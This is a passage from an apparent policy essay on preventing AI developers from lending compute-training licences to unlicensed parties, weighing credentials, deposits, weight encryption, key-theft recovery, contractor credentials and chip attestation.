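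They also describe single-use credentials. A user who shows one twice lets the checker use all her credentials. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) instead allows a fixed number of uses in each period. Methods like these could limit A to one run even if P and Q could not contact the regulator during the sale. But with only a few enormous orders to check, an online register would be simpler, and it would refuse the second use rather than punish A afterwards.

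### Answering the challenge for someone else

These systems deal with a lender who gives the borrower a secret, but a company can lend its licence without sharing one. D can forward P's challenge to A's office, have A's officer sign it, and send the answer back. The two-answer trick does not work on D, because D has no program that contains A's secret and cannot return A's officer to an earlier moment.

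A tamper-resistant device such as a smartcard, which Lysyanskaya and colleagues did not consider, could make lending even easier. If A kept its licence key on a card that signed challenges without revealing the key, it could lend D the card for 90 days and then take it back. A would risk the licence during that time, but not its bank account.

The regulator could require A to use the same key for its licence, its contracts and its bank, but this would be poor security. A's staff would use its most valuable key every day, and a thief who got it could do enormous damage. A could also avoid the threat by answering the challenges itself.

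Frequent challenges at least keep A involved. If P asks for two officers' signatures at random times each week, D needs their cooperation throughout the run. A member of the regulator's staff could join some of these sessions and ask the officers about the latest results. An officer who has rented out the company's name may not know the answers, although D could brief her beforehand.

### Giving a company something to lose

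A company has no secret valuable in quite the same way as a person's master key, so a regulator would have to create the equivalent through law, money or control of the model. In the earlier example, A lends its licence to D for $10 million.

The licence could make A responsible for everything anyone does under its keys, as GLEIF does with vLEIs. This would add little burden for honest companies. But A could pay the $10 million to its shareholders and have nothing left by the time the regulator acts. Holding the signing officers personally liable for false statements would help, because they would remain liable even if the company were dissolved.

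The regulator could require A to post a deposit, which A would forfeit if caught fronting for D, but D might provide the money. If the deposit is $150 million and D expects a one-in-ten chance of losing it, the expected cost is $15 million, on top of the $270 million D is already paying for the chips and A's fee. That may not deter D, so the regulator should ask where the deposit came from.

**Loss of all licences** is the closest parallel to all-or-nothing sharing. If A has four licences, each worth $50 million in future profit, a one-in-ten chance of losing them all costs it $20 million on average, twice D's fee. If A has only one licence, the same risk costs $5 million, so lending is still profitable. The penalty therefore deters established developers more than the small companies that D is most likely to approach. Barring A's owners and officers as well would make it harder for them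 to start again under another name.

P could encrypt the finished model with A's public key before releasing it, so that only A could open the model D had paid $270 million for. The borrower, rather than the lender, would then have to hand over something valuable. A might keep a copy, sell one to a competitor or demand another $50 million. The law could also make any agreement to lend a licence unenforceable, so that D could not sue.

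Encrypting the weights looks like the most promising of these measures because it worries D even if nobody detects the loan. It would not work if A and D trusted each other completely, for example because the same person secretly owned both. P would also have to block large transfers out of the data centre from the first day of the run, because the chips have to use the weights unencrypted during training and D's engineers could copy them then.

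### Stolen keys

Tying tokens to keys protects A if a thief copies a token, but not if the thief also gets the key. A can keep its private keys in hardware that signs messages without revealing the keys. A thief would then have to steal the device, or take over a computer connected to it and use the device to sign messages.

Requiring two officers to sign helps, provided they keep their devices in different places. The alert to A's third officer, who can object before P releases any chips, also helps. A thief who steals an engineer's key instead could submit jobs to an existing account, but could not open a new one or change where the weights go.

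If A reports a theft, the regulator should cancel the key and tell P immediately. A daily check by P would be too slow, because in 24 hours a thief with all 60,000 chips could use 1.44 million chip-hours, worth $2.9 million, or about 1 percent of the run. If P's tokens expire after an hour, the loss is closer to $120,000.

KERI, the key system underlying the vLEI, makes it easier to recover from a stolen key. When a company creates a key, it also commits to the next one without revealing it. Someone who steals the current key can misuse it for a while, but cannot replace it with their own key and lock the company out.

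If the regulator catches A lending its licence, A may also claim that a thief took its key. The regulator should ask when A noticed the theft and whether A reported it before or after anyone questioned it. It is hard to believe that a thief used two officers' devices every week for three months and paid a $260 million bill through A's bank account without A noticing.

### Contractors with their own keys

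Non-transferable credentials can hinder honest delegation. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, explains that passing on such an anonymous credential also means passing on the user's secret key. A company that wants a contractor to run its cluster for three months should not have to hand over its entire identity.

The vLEI allows a safer arrangement, in which A gives the contractor a separate credential for the contractor's own key. GLEIF's *Organizational Identity Digital Identification and Verification using LEIs* states that these credentials are for people who represent a company without being its official officers, and that the company can issue and revoke them itself. The issuing organisation also chooses the description of the role, according to HL7's *Interoperable Digital Identity and Patient Matching*, a guide for health data systems.

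A could limit the contractor's credential to starting, pausing and repairing jobs on one account for 90 days. The contractor could not download the weights, add users or link the licence to another provider. P would see the contractor's key on each command, which would identify the sender better than a shared password. If A fell out with the contractor, it could revoke the credential without changing its own keys.

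This would also have exposed F's forged letter, because a real contractor would have a credential from A. But if A were lending its licence to D, it could issue F a valid contractor's credential, so P should still check that the licence names the contractor.

### What the chips can prove

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can produce an attestation, a signed report about the hardware and the software running on it. The chip has a private key from the factory. When it starts up in secure mode, the system calculates a short code, or hash, from the software it loads. A checker sends a challenge, and the chip signs a report containing the challenge and the hash.

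With the right software, this could show the regulator that:

- the run used genuine H100s
- the chips ran the program that A had declared
- the program encrypted the finished weights with A's key
- the run stopped at 10^26 operations.

A secure device could also attest that it created A's private key and that the key cannot be copied. D would then have to use that device, and the regulator could inspect the device and the records of what it had signed.

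Developers often change their code during a long run, and each change produces a different hash. A regulator could not approve every change in advance, but it could require the engineer responsible to sign each one. It would then have a list of changes and who signed them, and could ask those engineers to explain their work. D's engineers might write the code and have A's engineers sign it, so the regulator should ask about the difficult changes.

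Suppose A trains a model for itself, then secretly repeats the run for E with the same code, data and chips. The attestations for the two runs would be the same apart from details such as the challenges and times. The chips don't record E's $300 million payment, and their reports stop when the encrypted weights leave P, so the reports cannot show whether A later decrypts the model in its office and gives E a copy.
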